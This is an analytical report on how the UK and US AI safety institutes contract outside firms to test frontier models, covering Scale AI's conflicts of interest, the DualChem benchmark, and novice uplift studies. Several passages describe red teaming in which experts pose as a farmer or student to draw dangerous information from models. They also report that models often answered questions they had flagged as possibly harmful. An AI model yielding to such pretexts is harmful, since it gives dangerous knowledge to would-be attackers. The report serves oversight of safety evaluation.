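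Under the second contract, Deloitte writes questions and grading rubrics, and supplies experts to attempt the tasks and grade answers. The institute gives detailed guidance for each piece of work, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Deloitte also helps calibrate the automatic grading software, a job listed in the original tender, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). About 9% of the work, or £85,500, was likely to go to a subcontractor for laboratory studies.

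Automated tests can't measure how much a model helps a person at a laboratory bench, so the institute hired Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, to run a randomised controlled trial. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes people with different levels of biology knowledge doing a laboratory task with help from internet search, a leading AI model or a human expert. Comparing the three groups shows how much the model adds to what people can already do with internet search, and how close its help comes to an expert's.

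RAND Europe, a research organisation in Cambridge, got a similar job for cyberattacks. According to DSIT (2025), it had to design and run a series of studies with people of varying ability, based on the attack scenarios the institute considered most important.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, has the narrower job of finding and paying participants and providing a platform for contacting them. According to Find a Tender, the institute planned about 20 uplift studies, each lasting around four hours and averaging 200 people, for a total of about 4,000 participants and 16,000 participant-hours. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants but some with up to 25,000.

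A study with two hundred people is large enough to find a large effect but not a small one. Suppose half of them use a model, half use internet search, and 50% of the search group succeed. If the model raises success to 70%, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by a standard calculation. If the model raises it only to 55%, the study would usually miss the increase, even though an increase that small could matter a great deal for a dangerous task.

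### The proposed £19.5 million framework

In January 2025 DSIT announced that it was considering a "framework" for the institute, an agreement that sets common terms with several suppliers and lets the buyer place orders under them later. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) gives an indicative value of £19.5 million over three years. DSIT wanted suppliers in nine areas:

- biology and chemistry
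- the use of AI for hacking
- safeguards, including red teaming
- crime committed with AI's help
- AI that persuades or deceives people
- AI's broader effects on society
- systems that act by themselves
- recruiting people for surveys
- AI that handles images and audio

Suppliers would have needed to meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protection against common internet attacks that would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing test questions. They would also have held material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for the more sensitive information in the lowest of the UK's three classification levels. DSIT planned a separate security schedule for the framework but intended to release it only when it invited bids.

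DSIT invited suppliers to an online meeting on 6 February and expected to publish the contract notice on 1 May 2025. In March the institute held a networking day in London for potential suppliers. Stotles' *AISI Industry Day* warns that attending would not put a firm on any approved list.

The framework probably never came into being. DSIT had said that the framework might not go ahead, and after the planned launch date it kept using the existing government list for AI services. It used that list for both £5 million contracts in summer 2025 and for an order with RAND Europe dated 5 December. DSIT could have run both systems at once, but the Rethink Priorities and Prolific contracts fit the framework's research areas almost exactly, so it would be strange for DSIT to award them outside the framework if it existed.

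The existing list doesn't suit this kind of work well. RAND Europe's December order covers tracking the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, yet DSIT's *Monitoring AI Adoption and Risks in Critical National Infrastructure* (2025) lists it under categories including "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots". The section for special terms is blank. A dedicated framework could have given every supplier the same rules on handling dangerous findings, working for developers and reusing tests, though DSIT didn't promise any such rules in its announcement.

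### Notices that arrived after the work was over

DSIT published the notice for Smarter Society's contract on 9 October 2025, almost a year after awarding the contract and six months after it ended. It had published the notice for Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag contract a week earlier, two days after that contract ended. A rival that wanted to object to either award would have learned of it only after the contract was over.

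Other notices came much sooner. DSIT published the £5 million Rethink Priorities award within two days and both September 2024 Pattern Labs awards within a month. The two very late notices appeared a week apart, which suggests officials were clearing a backlog rather than hiding the contracts.

Even when notices are published promptly, someone searching the government's sites by title, category or supplier name could easily miss several of these contracts. Prolific's notice is titled "5000000", and FutureHouse's is titled "235084". DSIT classified the capture-the-flag tests as a "surveillance system" and misspelled the supplier's name as "Rethinks Priorities". Gray Swan's notice also gives an award date 20 days after the notice was published.

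## Scale AI and the US institute

Scale AI, the US institute's best-known outside tester, works under an agreement that bars the institute from paying it. The San Francisco company mainly sells training data, the examples and corrections that developers use to teach their models. In February 2025, Scale and the institute agreed to design tests together for Scale to run on developers' models. Four months later Meta, itself a developer, bought almost half of Scale. The partnership's first public test, on chemistry, came out in October 2026.

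### What the agreement offered developers

Scale announced the agreement the week of the Paris AI summit. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* called the company the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. That description is a little misleading, because developers would decide whether their models were tested and who saw the results.

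According to Scale AI, the US institute and Scale's research group, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), would develop new tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models, including before release. They could share the results with the US institute and similar institutes in other countries, or keep them private. The US institute would use any data it received to help write standards and policies.

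The plan had some advantages for small developers. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the institute, so a start-up had no obvious way to get its model tested. Scale also promised that a developer could test once and send the same results to several governments. Ten countries then belonged to the international network of institutes, and separate tests for each would have taken a small company a lot of time.

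Scale argued that governments would benefit too, because building their own testing systems would be slow and expensive and would probably not meet demand. That argument looks weaker now that the US institute has completed dozens of evaluations under its direct agreements with developers. But all five companies with those agreements are large or well funded, so the argument still partly applies to other developers.

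Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects for the planned tests. It did not name chemical, biological or cyber weapons, even though SEAL had already helped create a test of knowledge that could be useful in biological and cyber attacks. Scale compared the planned tests to college-readiness tests for students.

Those subjects suit a voluntary scheme because developers can advertise a high score in mathematics. They have much less reason to share a high score on a test of how to make nerve gas.

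Optional sharing could also mislead the institute. Suppose ten developers test how well their models refuse dangerous requests, and only the six with good results share them. The institute would see six good results and might think models in general were safer than they are. It could correct for this if it knew that ten developers had tested their models, but Scale didn't say whether it would report that number.

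The plan also gave Scale two roles. Scale would design the tests as the institute's research partner but run them as an evaluator commissioned by developers, because each developer would choose whether to use Scale.

### Who paid, and was there a competition?

The agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A federal laboratory uses a CRADA to do joint research with a company, university or other outside body. Under the law on CRADAs, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but not money, and a CRADA is not a purchasing contract. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a US defence guide to types of agreement, gives the same rule on money and lists testing and evaluation among the uses of a CRADA.

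Under a CRADA, NIST can receive money or contributions such as staff time from its partner. Scale therefore probably covered its own costs, including pay for the experts who wrote the chemistry questions. Neither side has said whether Scale also gave NIST money. Scale hasn't said whether developers would pay for testing, though a fee seems likely because it already sells evaluations.

Scale benefited from the unpaid work because it learned what kinds of tests the government wanted and could tell customers that it was the government's testing partner. It may also have hoped to win paid government work later.

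The institute gets free help but has less control than a paying customer would. Unlike DSIT, which pays Faculty, it has no payment to withhold. It can refuse to use a test it thinks is bad, but Scale can still publish the test and sell similar ones, unless their agreement prevents this.

There is no public sign of a competition. The law on CRADAs doesn't require one, but it does require laboratory directors to give special consideration to small firms and to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there. According to an archived 2008 NIST page, a CRADA begins with the NIST scientists who would do the work. If they think a collaboration would benefit both sides, one of them prepares a project description with the partner and sends it to NIST's managers for approval.

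Scale's agreement seems to have started in a similar way. Max Fenkell, the company's global head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came out of Scale's contact with the newly formed institute. This suggests that Scale helped shape the project before anyone else could have bid for it.

The lack of competition is less worrying here than in Faculty's £1 million award, because the US institute didn't spend public money on Scale and could still sign similar agreements with other firms. But official approval is valuable to a company that sells testing. Other evaluators might have wanted to be the institute's first outside tester, and they had no public chance to apply.

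### What the public can see

Almost everything known about the agreement comes from Scale. FedScoop based its 2025 report on a press release the company gave it in advance. The institute does not seem to have published its own statement or the text of the agreement.

The institute announced a later CRADA in March 2026, this one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with private data. NIST's short announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), explains the purpose of the research and gives an address for questions, which is more than the institute seems to have published about Scale.

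The law requires agencies to keep a record of their CRADAs, but the section that authorizes these agreements doesn't require them to be published. That section forbids the government to disclose a partner's trade secrets and lets it keep some research results confidential, usually for up to five years. Some confidentiality is useful for a test with secret questions, but the same rule could keep an embarrassing finding about a commercial model from the public until the model was obsolete.

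It is also hard to tell who can reuse the tests. According to NIST (2009), each side of a CRADA may own the intellectual property its employees create, and the partner gets the first option to license inventions that NIST's staff make during the project. The government normally gets a free licence to use inventions by the partner's staff. A list of chemistry questions may not count as an invention, but if Scale's experts wrote the questions, Scale probably owns them.

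This is nearly the reverse of Faculty's December 2024 order, under which the UK institute owned the work and Faculty had to give notice before reusing it. Scale may have accepted a similar restriction, but the public can't check whether it did.

The law's rules on conflicts of interest concern government employees. For example, an agency has to consider the potential conflict when a former employee negotiates a CRADA with it. The law doesn't require a similar check on the partner's other customers. NIST's standard CRADA (2018) requires a partner's team to follow NIST's rules on safety, security and conduct while on NIST property. That requirement wouldn't stop Scale from selling training data to a company whose model it was testing.

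### Scale's earlier government work

Scale already had experience testing models for the US government. In February 2024 it announced a one-year contract with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to create a way of testing large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that work mainly with text) for the department. Scale AI (2024) described the contract as the department adopting a testing method the company had published the previous summer.

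The Defense Department was buying testing to inform its own decisions. It had strong reason to want accurate results, because it needed to know whether a model made serious mistakes before relying on it. Under the institute's agreement, the developer would instead be Scale's customer and might prefer a flattering result.

Scale had also joined the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil society organisations that helped develop guidelines on subjects such as red teaming and tests of dangerous abilities. In its announcement, Scale praised the Biden administration for recognising the value of testing. Membership gave the company another way to get to know the institute's staff, but didn't make it an official evaluator.

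### Selling training data to the companies it tests

Scale's ties to developers created a conflict of interest before Meta invested. Godoy reports in *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* that Scale hires gig workers to label data by hand, and that its customers in June 2025 included Microsoft and OpenAI. Google was also a customer, and Meta had been one since 2019. For these customers, a worker might write a good answer to a difficult question or choose the better of two answers from a model. The developer then trains its model on thousands of these examples.

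Like Faculty, Scale has a reason to test its customers' models leniently. It could accept doubtful answers as correct, or choose subjects in which those models already do well, without falsifying any scores.

Scale could also make a test less useful by selling training data that is too similar to it. A chemist might write questions for a secret test in March and training examples for a developer in April. Even if the chemist never copies a question, the examples may cover the same reactions and use the same style of answer. The developer's model would then do better on the test than on other questions of equal difficulty.

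Scale could reduce this risk by using different people for the two jobs and checking new training data for similarities to the test. Its announcement of the agreement describes neither precaution, though Scale may take them.

SEAL is part of the same commercial business. When Scale AI launched the lab, it promised to develop "evaluation products" and to keep offering custom tests to customers. It also planned to work with the frontier developers that were already its partners. The lab therefore had reasons to keep developers happy besides Scale's sales of training data.

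These ties also make Scale better at the work. It can quickly find hundreds of specialists, which is one of the hardest parts of writing a good test.

Before Meta's investment, competition between Scale's customers gave Scale some incentive not to favour any one of them. If Google learned that Scale had tested OpenAI's models leniently, Scale could lose Google's business. This competition didn't discourage tests that were too easy for everyone.

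### Meta buys almost half the company

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Godoy gives the price as $14.8 billion. At the lower price, Scale was worth about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege became Scale's interim chief executive.

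Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta can't use them to choose Scale's directors. For the same reason, the deal didn't need the antitrust review required for purchases that give the buyer control, though regulators could still investigate it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for scrutiny of the deal. An antitrust investigation would examine whether the deal harmed competition, not whether Scale could still test Meta's models fairly.

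Reuters soon reported that Google had decided to cut ties with Scale because of Meta's stake, and that other customers were considering doing less business with it. Scale said its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customers' data, but it wouldn't discuss Google.

Google had good reason to worry, because an order for training data can reveal a developer's plans. If a company asks for 50,000 examples of legal reasoning, its next model will probably be better at law. A competitor could learn this from the size and subject of the order without seeing any of the examples.

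Testing an unreleased model could reveal even more, because the tester learns what the model can do and perhaps when it will come out. Google would probably not let Scale test one after deciding it couldn't buy training data from Scale. The investment could therefore damage the voluntary testing plan even if nobody at Scale passed anything to Meta. Google later agreed to give the institute early access to its models directly, which avoids the problem.

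The deal also weakened the protection that came from having many competing customers. As other developers leave, Meta's business matters more to Scale. Meta is also now a major shareholder in Scale and employs its former chief executive. Scale therefore has more reason to avoid publishing a result that embarrasses Meta.

### Do Scale's assurances answer these concerns?

Scale responded to its customers within days. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Scale would stay independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Meta would have the same protections and restrictions as any other customer. Wang would take no part in day-to-day management, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, meaning that a director stays out of matters in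 which he has a competing interest. In an interview on 1 July, Droege denied that Meta would get preferential access to anything.

These promises deal best with the risk that Meta could see a competitor's data. Scale keeps each customer's data separate, and outside security firms test its systems. It also meets several security standards, including one the US government uses for cloud services. If Scale follows its own rules, a Meta engineer should not be able to open Google's files.

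Wang's position is harder to manage because board members normally learn about a company's finances and large contracts. A Meta executive might learn something useful even from a sudden rise in income from one customer. Recusal only works if someone recognises the conflict before Wang sees the information, and security tests can't detect what he remembers when he returns to his job at Meta.

The promises do much less to ensure fair testing. Scale could keep every secret and still judge Meta's model leniently. Treating Meta like any other customer doesn't solve this, because Scale already had a reason to please its other customers.

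The promises also don't address the risk that training data will resemble a secret test. Keeping Google's data apart from Meta's doesn't separate the people who write tests from those who write training examples. Lennon and Levinson were answering worried customers, so they understandably concentrated on customers' data, and they didn't mention the agreement with the US institute. But a government that relies on Scale's tests needs assurances about how Scale writes and marks them.

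### The agreement with Korea's institute

Scale continued to work with other governments after Meta's investment. On 28 October 2025, four months after the deal, Scale and the Korea AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding. They planned to share data, build new benchmarks and search for weaknesses in frontier models, according to Scale AI (2025). The two had already worked together on research and red teaming.

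The memorandum gives Scale a broader role than the one it announced in the United States. Besides the technical work, Scale and the Korean institute planned to develop safety standards and inform how Korea implements its AI Basic Act. Scale would thus advise on rules for an industry that includes its customers and its largest known investor.

Scale's announcement doesn't mention Meta or payment, or describe any safeguard against conflicts of interest. The Korean institute presumably knew about Meta's investment in Scale, which had been reported around the world, and may have discussed it with Scale in private.

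### DualChem, the first public test

Scale published DualChem on 28 October 2026, 20 months after signing the US agreement. The test contains 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, such as how to design, make and purify a molecule. Such knowledge is "dual-use", meaning that it can serve good or harmful purposes. For example, a graduate student and someone trying to make a poison may both need to know why a reaction keeps failing.

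Scale says most earlier safety tests used openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale had asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, explained in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that the institute and other government specialists also helped decide what the test should cover and how to sort the questions into types.

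This makes it harder for Scale to build a test around its customers' strengths. Some risk remains because Scale tested the models and published the findings itself. Fenkell said analysing the results and making policy decisions should be the government's job.

Scale tested more than 30 frontier models on 600 questions. On average, the models answered about 50% correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models often identified a question as having a possible harmful use but answered it anyway.

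That isn't always a mistake, because every question also has a legitimate use, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to many honest chemists. But a model should refuse more often when the possible harm is large and the benefit is small. Sehwag told FedScoop that the models did not follow this pattern. Their ratings of each risk's severity also agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

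Scale also ran a small test of human uplift, meaning how much a model's help improves people's performance. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry got about 32% of the tasks right by themselves and about 48% with a model's help. That is a large improvement, but Sehwag's summary doesn't specify whether the first group could search the internet. If they couldn't, some of the gain may come from information they could easily have found without AI.

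The people with a model's help also did no better than the average model did alone, and much worse than the best models. They may have used a weaker model, faced harder questions or ignored correct advice. The results don't show how a complete beginner would do, because all these participants had studied chemistry for years. Answering a question correctly is also much easier than making a dangerous chemical in a laboratory.

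### Can anyone check the results?

Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Fenkell argued that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely available ones, meaning they learn to do well on a particular test without getting better at the subject.

Secrecy makes the scores harder to check because independent chemists can't look for bad questions and other laboratories can't repeat the test without Scale's help. The US institute is probably the only outside body well placed to do either, but neither Scale nor the institute has said publicly that the institute has the full test and has run it separately.

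The questions may also be less secret than Fenkell suggests. To test a model that runs only on a developer's computers, a tester normally has to send the questions to those computers. The developer wouldn't receive the correct answers, but it could keep a copy of the questions unless its agreement with the tester forbids this. After one round of testing, Scale can't be sure that nobody else has the questions.

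The institute is doing research with OpenMined, whose software is meant to let people run evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. If the software works well enough for frontier models, a developer could eventually allow a test without seeing the questions, and the tester could run it without getting a copy of the model.

DualChem's findings are some evidence that Scale is willing to criticise developers, since it would have been easier to announce that the models were safe. But Scale is unlikely to lose any particular customer by criticising more than 30 models at once. The findings could also help its sales, because a developer whose model judges risks badly may want more training data from experts. Scale's page about DualChem ends with the company's usual advertisement offering help with a "data bottleneck".

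### What has happened to the original plan?

The agreement was still active in October 2026, after Meta's investment and two changes to the institute's name. Fenkell wouldn't give FedScoop details of any other work with the institute, but he called the company's discussions with it "great".

DualChem covers chemistry, which was not among the subjects Scale announced in 2025. So far, the partnership has released no public test in mathematics, reasoning or coding.

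It is also unclear whether the voluntary testing service ever opened. In February 2025 Scale promised to give interested companies more details within weeks. No developer is publicly known to have brought an unreleased model to Scale under the agreement or to have shared the results with the institute. This could have happened privately, because the plan let developers keep their results to themselves. The DualChem scores don't show that the service opened, since Scale could have tested publicly available models without a special arrangement with their developers.

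Fenkell called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and offered to have Scale build similar tests in any subject the government cares about. Scale has already developed a second test with a government agency, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The test, published in November 2026, measures legal reasoning under Singapore's law. It covers 1,860 legal situations, and Scale used it on 19 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

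A CRADA would be a poor way to pay for a large US testing programme, because Scale would have to cover its own costs for each test. If the government wanted dozens of tests, it would probably have to buy them, and other firms could then ask to compete.

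## The US institute's chemical, biological and cyber testing contracts

The US institute does pay some of its outside testers. In August 2025, six months after the unpaid agreement with Scale AI, NIST signed agreements on the institute's behalf with five organisations to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research organisation in Columbus, Ohio
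- Deloitte Consulting, the US consulting arm of Deloitte, which also builds chemistry and biology tests for the UK institute
- Frontier Design Group, a consultancy in Alexandria, Virginia
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm in Austin, Texas, that belongs to the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute

NIST also ordered cyber tests from Analygence, a small company in Maryland, starting on 1 September.

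### An open competition

NIST first asked possible suppliers to describe their experience, with replies due by 13 November 2024. It wanted organisations that had already assessed the chemical or biological abilities of frontier models. Experience of checking AI products for hospitals or drug companies didn't count. This requirement favoured firms that had worked for model developers, which were among the few customers for frontier model tests in 2024.

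NIST invited bids from organisations of any size on 2 April 2025 in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). NIST used simplified purchasing rules, which let an agency buy commercial services with less paperwork than a normal federal tender. It amended the invitation four times, mainly to answer bidders' questions. The last amendment, on 29 May, also changed the description of the work and extended the deadline to 17 June.

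NIST chose the five organisations on 14 August, four and a half months after inviting bids. The UK institute's open tender for similar tests took six months.

NIST still needed approvals under President Trump's executive order on cutting government costs, and it warned that it might cancel the purchase without paying bidders for their time. That risk may have put off small firms. The award notice doesn't give the number of bids, so it is hard to judge how strong the competition was. But other firms had a public chance to bid, which they did not have for Faculty's direct awards or Scale's agreement.

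### How an agreement becomes paid work

The five organisations hold basic ordering agreements. Each agreement sets the terms for any later orders but doesn't commit the government to buy anything. Agencies use them when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it, or what it will cost.

The institute pays an organisation only through task orders, each of which describes a particular job and its price. For example, it could order 200 chemistry questions from Signature Science by a certain date. The two sides have already agreed on the general terms, so they only need to settle the questions, the deadline and the price.

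The arrangement makes it hard for contractors to hire specialists such as virologists, because the institute may never place an order. If the institute suddenly needs help during a two-week testing window, the right specialists may be busy with other customers.

SecureBio received a $331,800 order on 17 October 2025, two months after the agreements began, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. It is the only publicly known order under the five agreements. SecureBio's leaders call it only a "Bio R&D contract" in Mueller and Donoughe (2026), *2025 in Review*, so the work could be test questions, a human uplift study or something else.

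The agreements' first year ended on 17 August 2026. NIST could then extend them for a year at a time, up to four times. It is unclear whether NIST used the first extension, but it had little reason not to, since extending an agreement doesn't commit it to spending anything.

### One ceiling or five?

NIST announced the awards under the same title as the invitation, with a "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3 million. The five organisations probably share this limit, because the notice covers all of them and gives only this one total. Signature Science (2025) also wrote that the institute would place orders "under a $3M ceiling", although a firm with its own separate limit might have written the same.

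Federal Compass lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone, which is the main evidence that each agreement had its own limit. But a database could easily show a shared limit on each organisation's page. Five separate limits would total $15 million, while the simplified purchasing rules generally covered purchases of up to $7.5 million at the time. This suggests a shared limit but isn't conclusive, because a higher threshold applied to some purchases for defence against chemical and biological attacks.

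If the organisations share the limit and NIST uses all five years, it can spend an average of $600,000 a year. An even split would give each organisation $120,000 a year, probably less than the full cost of employing one experienced specialist. If the limit applies to each organisation separately, each could receive $600,000 a year.

NIST doesn't have to divide the money evenly, and so far it hasn't. SecureBio's first order is worth almost three times an even yearly share and uses 11% of the shared $3 million limit, which would cover only nine orders of that size over five years. For comparison, the UK institute's two chemistry and biology contracts with Deloitte are worth £1.35 million.

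### What the contractors may have to do

The 2024 request for information lists six kinds of work:

- writing questions and answers for automated tests
- red teaming
- running human uplift studies in laboratories
- testing models before and after their release
- developing new testing methods, including automated tests based on the results of uplift studies
- finding ways to test how well AI can design biological molecules and systems

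NIST wanted to know whether models could suggest new chemical or biological agents, plan and troubleshoot laboratory work, or help someone evade biosecurity measures. It also asked about "tacit knowledge", the know-how that scientists usually learn by working beside someone experienced. NIST later revised the description of the work, so the final list of topics may differ.

The institute can't promise a contractor access to a model if the developer refuses. The invitation mentions pre-deployment testing but doesn't guarantee that any of the five will see an unreleased model.

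The invitation also has no rules on who owns the tests, who may publish the results, or what a contractor must do if it also works for the developer of a model it tests. NIST could have put such rules in the detailed request for quotation or in individual orders, and general federal rules on conflicts of interest may cover part of the problem. But NIST's announcements don't show whether SecureBio could write a test question for the institute and later license it to OpenAI. Faculty's December 2024 order does settle this point for the UK institute.

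### Testing novices at a computer

SecureBio has published a human uplift study that it ran with Scale AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped people with little biology experience solve difficult problems on a computer.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI models and without them. The researchers could then compare each person's results under both conditions, so that one unusually clever participant wouldn't distort the comparison.

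Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks. Most did only one task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The people without models could still search the internet, but they had to avoid Google's AI summaries. The others could switch between several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Someone planning an attack could also switch between models, so testing one model at a time might underestimate the danger.

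Novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that experts also took without AI, the novices with models scored higher than the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, as happened in Scale's DualChem test. An automated test can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, at least until the novice learns to use it better.

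About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, even though the models had safeguards.

The study's written results come from only ten people, and some participants had experience writing prompts or testing models, which a typical novice wouldn't have. A few people found questions from two of the tests online. SecureBio also built at least five of the eight tests, so the study isn't an independent check on whether those tests measure the right things.

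The study also wouldn't meet NIST's own definition of a human uplift study, which requires laboratory procedures.

### Testing novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation that isn't one of the five contractors, ran a much larger study in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The study ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

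Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks included keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a participant belonged to. The models' safety classifiers were turned off.

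Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Because so few people finished, the results don't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval ranged from models making success about a quarter as likely to making it 2.6 times as likely.

Some results suggested that the models helped. About 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance. People with models also tended to complete more steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

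The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

The two studies are consistent because SecureBio and Scale measured whether novices could find answers, while Active Site measured whether they could do the work. The second study suggests that laboratory skill was still a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon in mid-2025. With only the first study, the institute might conclude that AI had removed most of the difficulty. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so they could help novices more in the laboratory now.

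Laboratory studies are also expensive. If all 153 participants had attended every session, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the study. Paying them $20 an hour would cost about $477,000, not counting the laboratory, materials or staff. That is about four-fifths of the average of $600,000 a year that the institute can spend under the shared ceiling.

### Red teaming by weapons specialists

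Signature Science offers laboratory uplift studies and red teaming. In red teaming, its chemical and biological threat experts play the role of people trying to cause harm. They check whether a model gives out dangerous information or can be tricked into doing so. The scenarios cover harm to livestock and crops as well as people.

Suppose an expert pretends to be someone who wants to destroy a wheat harvest. The expert might start with an openly harmful request, then ask for the same information while posing as a worried farmer or a student. If the model answers, the expert has to judge whether the answer is correct and whether an ordinary internet search would have found it, because an answer that is wrong or already in standard textbooks adds little danger.

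An expert also knows what to ask next, which most novices don't. Experts who red-team a model can therefore find a dangerous ability that an uplift study misses, but their tests can't show how many novices would succeed in using it. Red teaming also has no comparison group, and two experts may judge the same answer differently.

Signature Science also says its experts try to correct false scientific information in models. Such corrections are useful for ordinary chemistry, but correcting a mistake in a dangerous procedure would make the model more harmful. The firm doesn't explain how it separates the two cases. Its experts could report that an answer was wrong without supplying the right one.

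### What SecureBio and Signature Science do for developers

SecureBio works closely with the companies whose models the institute tests. According to Mueller and Donoughe, it licenses its tests to several frontier developers and assesses some models before their release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests in documents about their models or safety policies. SecureBio also has testing work for the European AI Office.

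SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, supported the test's development through the AI Safety Fund, according to the forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The forum also helped pay for a laboratory uplift study that has the same design as Active Site's and is almost certainly the same study.

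Developers still use SecureBio's tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a coding model from Meta, includes the virology test and SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, also uses both. On the virology test, Beam answered only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need an image.

Using the same test lets governments and developers compare results, but the institute would learn more from giving the model new questions than from repeating a test the developer has already run. The institute would get more for its money if SecureBio wrote new questions for it and kept them from developers.

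SecureBio has also supplied lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to remove material from the training data of several frontier models. This seems valuable because a model trained without dangerous material should be less able to explain it.

However, helping developers filter training data creates a problem if SecureBio then tests the same models for the institute. If its experts overlook a dangerous technique when they list what to remove, the developer will leave material about it in the training data, and SecureBio's test may not cover it either. The model would then get a falsely reassuring score, even if everyone at SecureBio were honest. The institute could reduce this risk by asking Battelle or Signature Science to test models that SecureBio had helped to make safer.

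SecureBio is funded by developers, government work and a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Mueller and Donoughe don't give the amounts, so it isn't clear how much SecureBio would lose if a developer stopped buying its tests.

Signature Science launched its AI safety service in 2023 and offers it to government agencies and developers, but its announcement doesn't name any developer that has used it.

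### A bigger order for cyber tests

For the institute's cyber tests, NIST chose a single company, Analygence, and gave it a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338, according to HigherGov (2025). That maximum is about three and a half times what the institute can spend on chemistry and biology in an average year under the shared ceiling, and about a fifth of the institute's $10 million annual budget.

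NIST initially set aside $813,700, or 39% of the full amount, and could add more as the work went on. It pays Analygence for hours worked rather than for each finished test. The institute can therefore change what it asks for without renegotiating a price for every task, but it pays more if a task takes longer than expected.

Only small businesses could compete, and NIST placed the order through an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support. NIST received two bids, compared with 18 for the UK institute's £5 million cyber and autonomy contract. These limits probably saved time, but they kept out large companies and any specialist AI tester that didn't already have a place on the NIST contract.

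In a January 2025 notice, NIST had asked for information from possible suppliers with experience testing frontier models' cyber abilities. It was interested in work including tests based on realistic attacks, practice networks, and measurements of how long human experts take to do the same tasks. It also considered research into how criminals use AI in real attacks. The title of Analygence's order mentions only the development of test tasks.

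Analygence was already a NIST contractor. It helped NIST process reports of software flaws for the National Vulnerability Database, a public list that security teams use to find weaknesses in their systems (Edwards, 2024, *NIST Selects Analygence for 125M Cyber Vulnerability Processing Support Contract*). It also won a $1.75 million order for cybersecurity analysis and email support (OrangeSlices AI, *ANALYGENCE wins NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS) IDIQ support task*).

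Knowledge of software flaws helps with writing cyber tests, but designing a fair test for an AI model also requires other skills. For example, the designer has to make sure the model can't find the answer in a file left in the practice system. Analygence may have staff with these skills, or it could hire a specialist subcontractor. NIST warned in its January notice that if it reserved the work for small businesses, the winner could pass no more than half of the money to larger firms.

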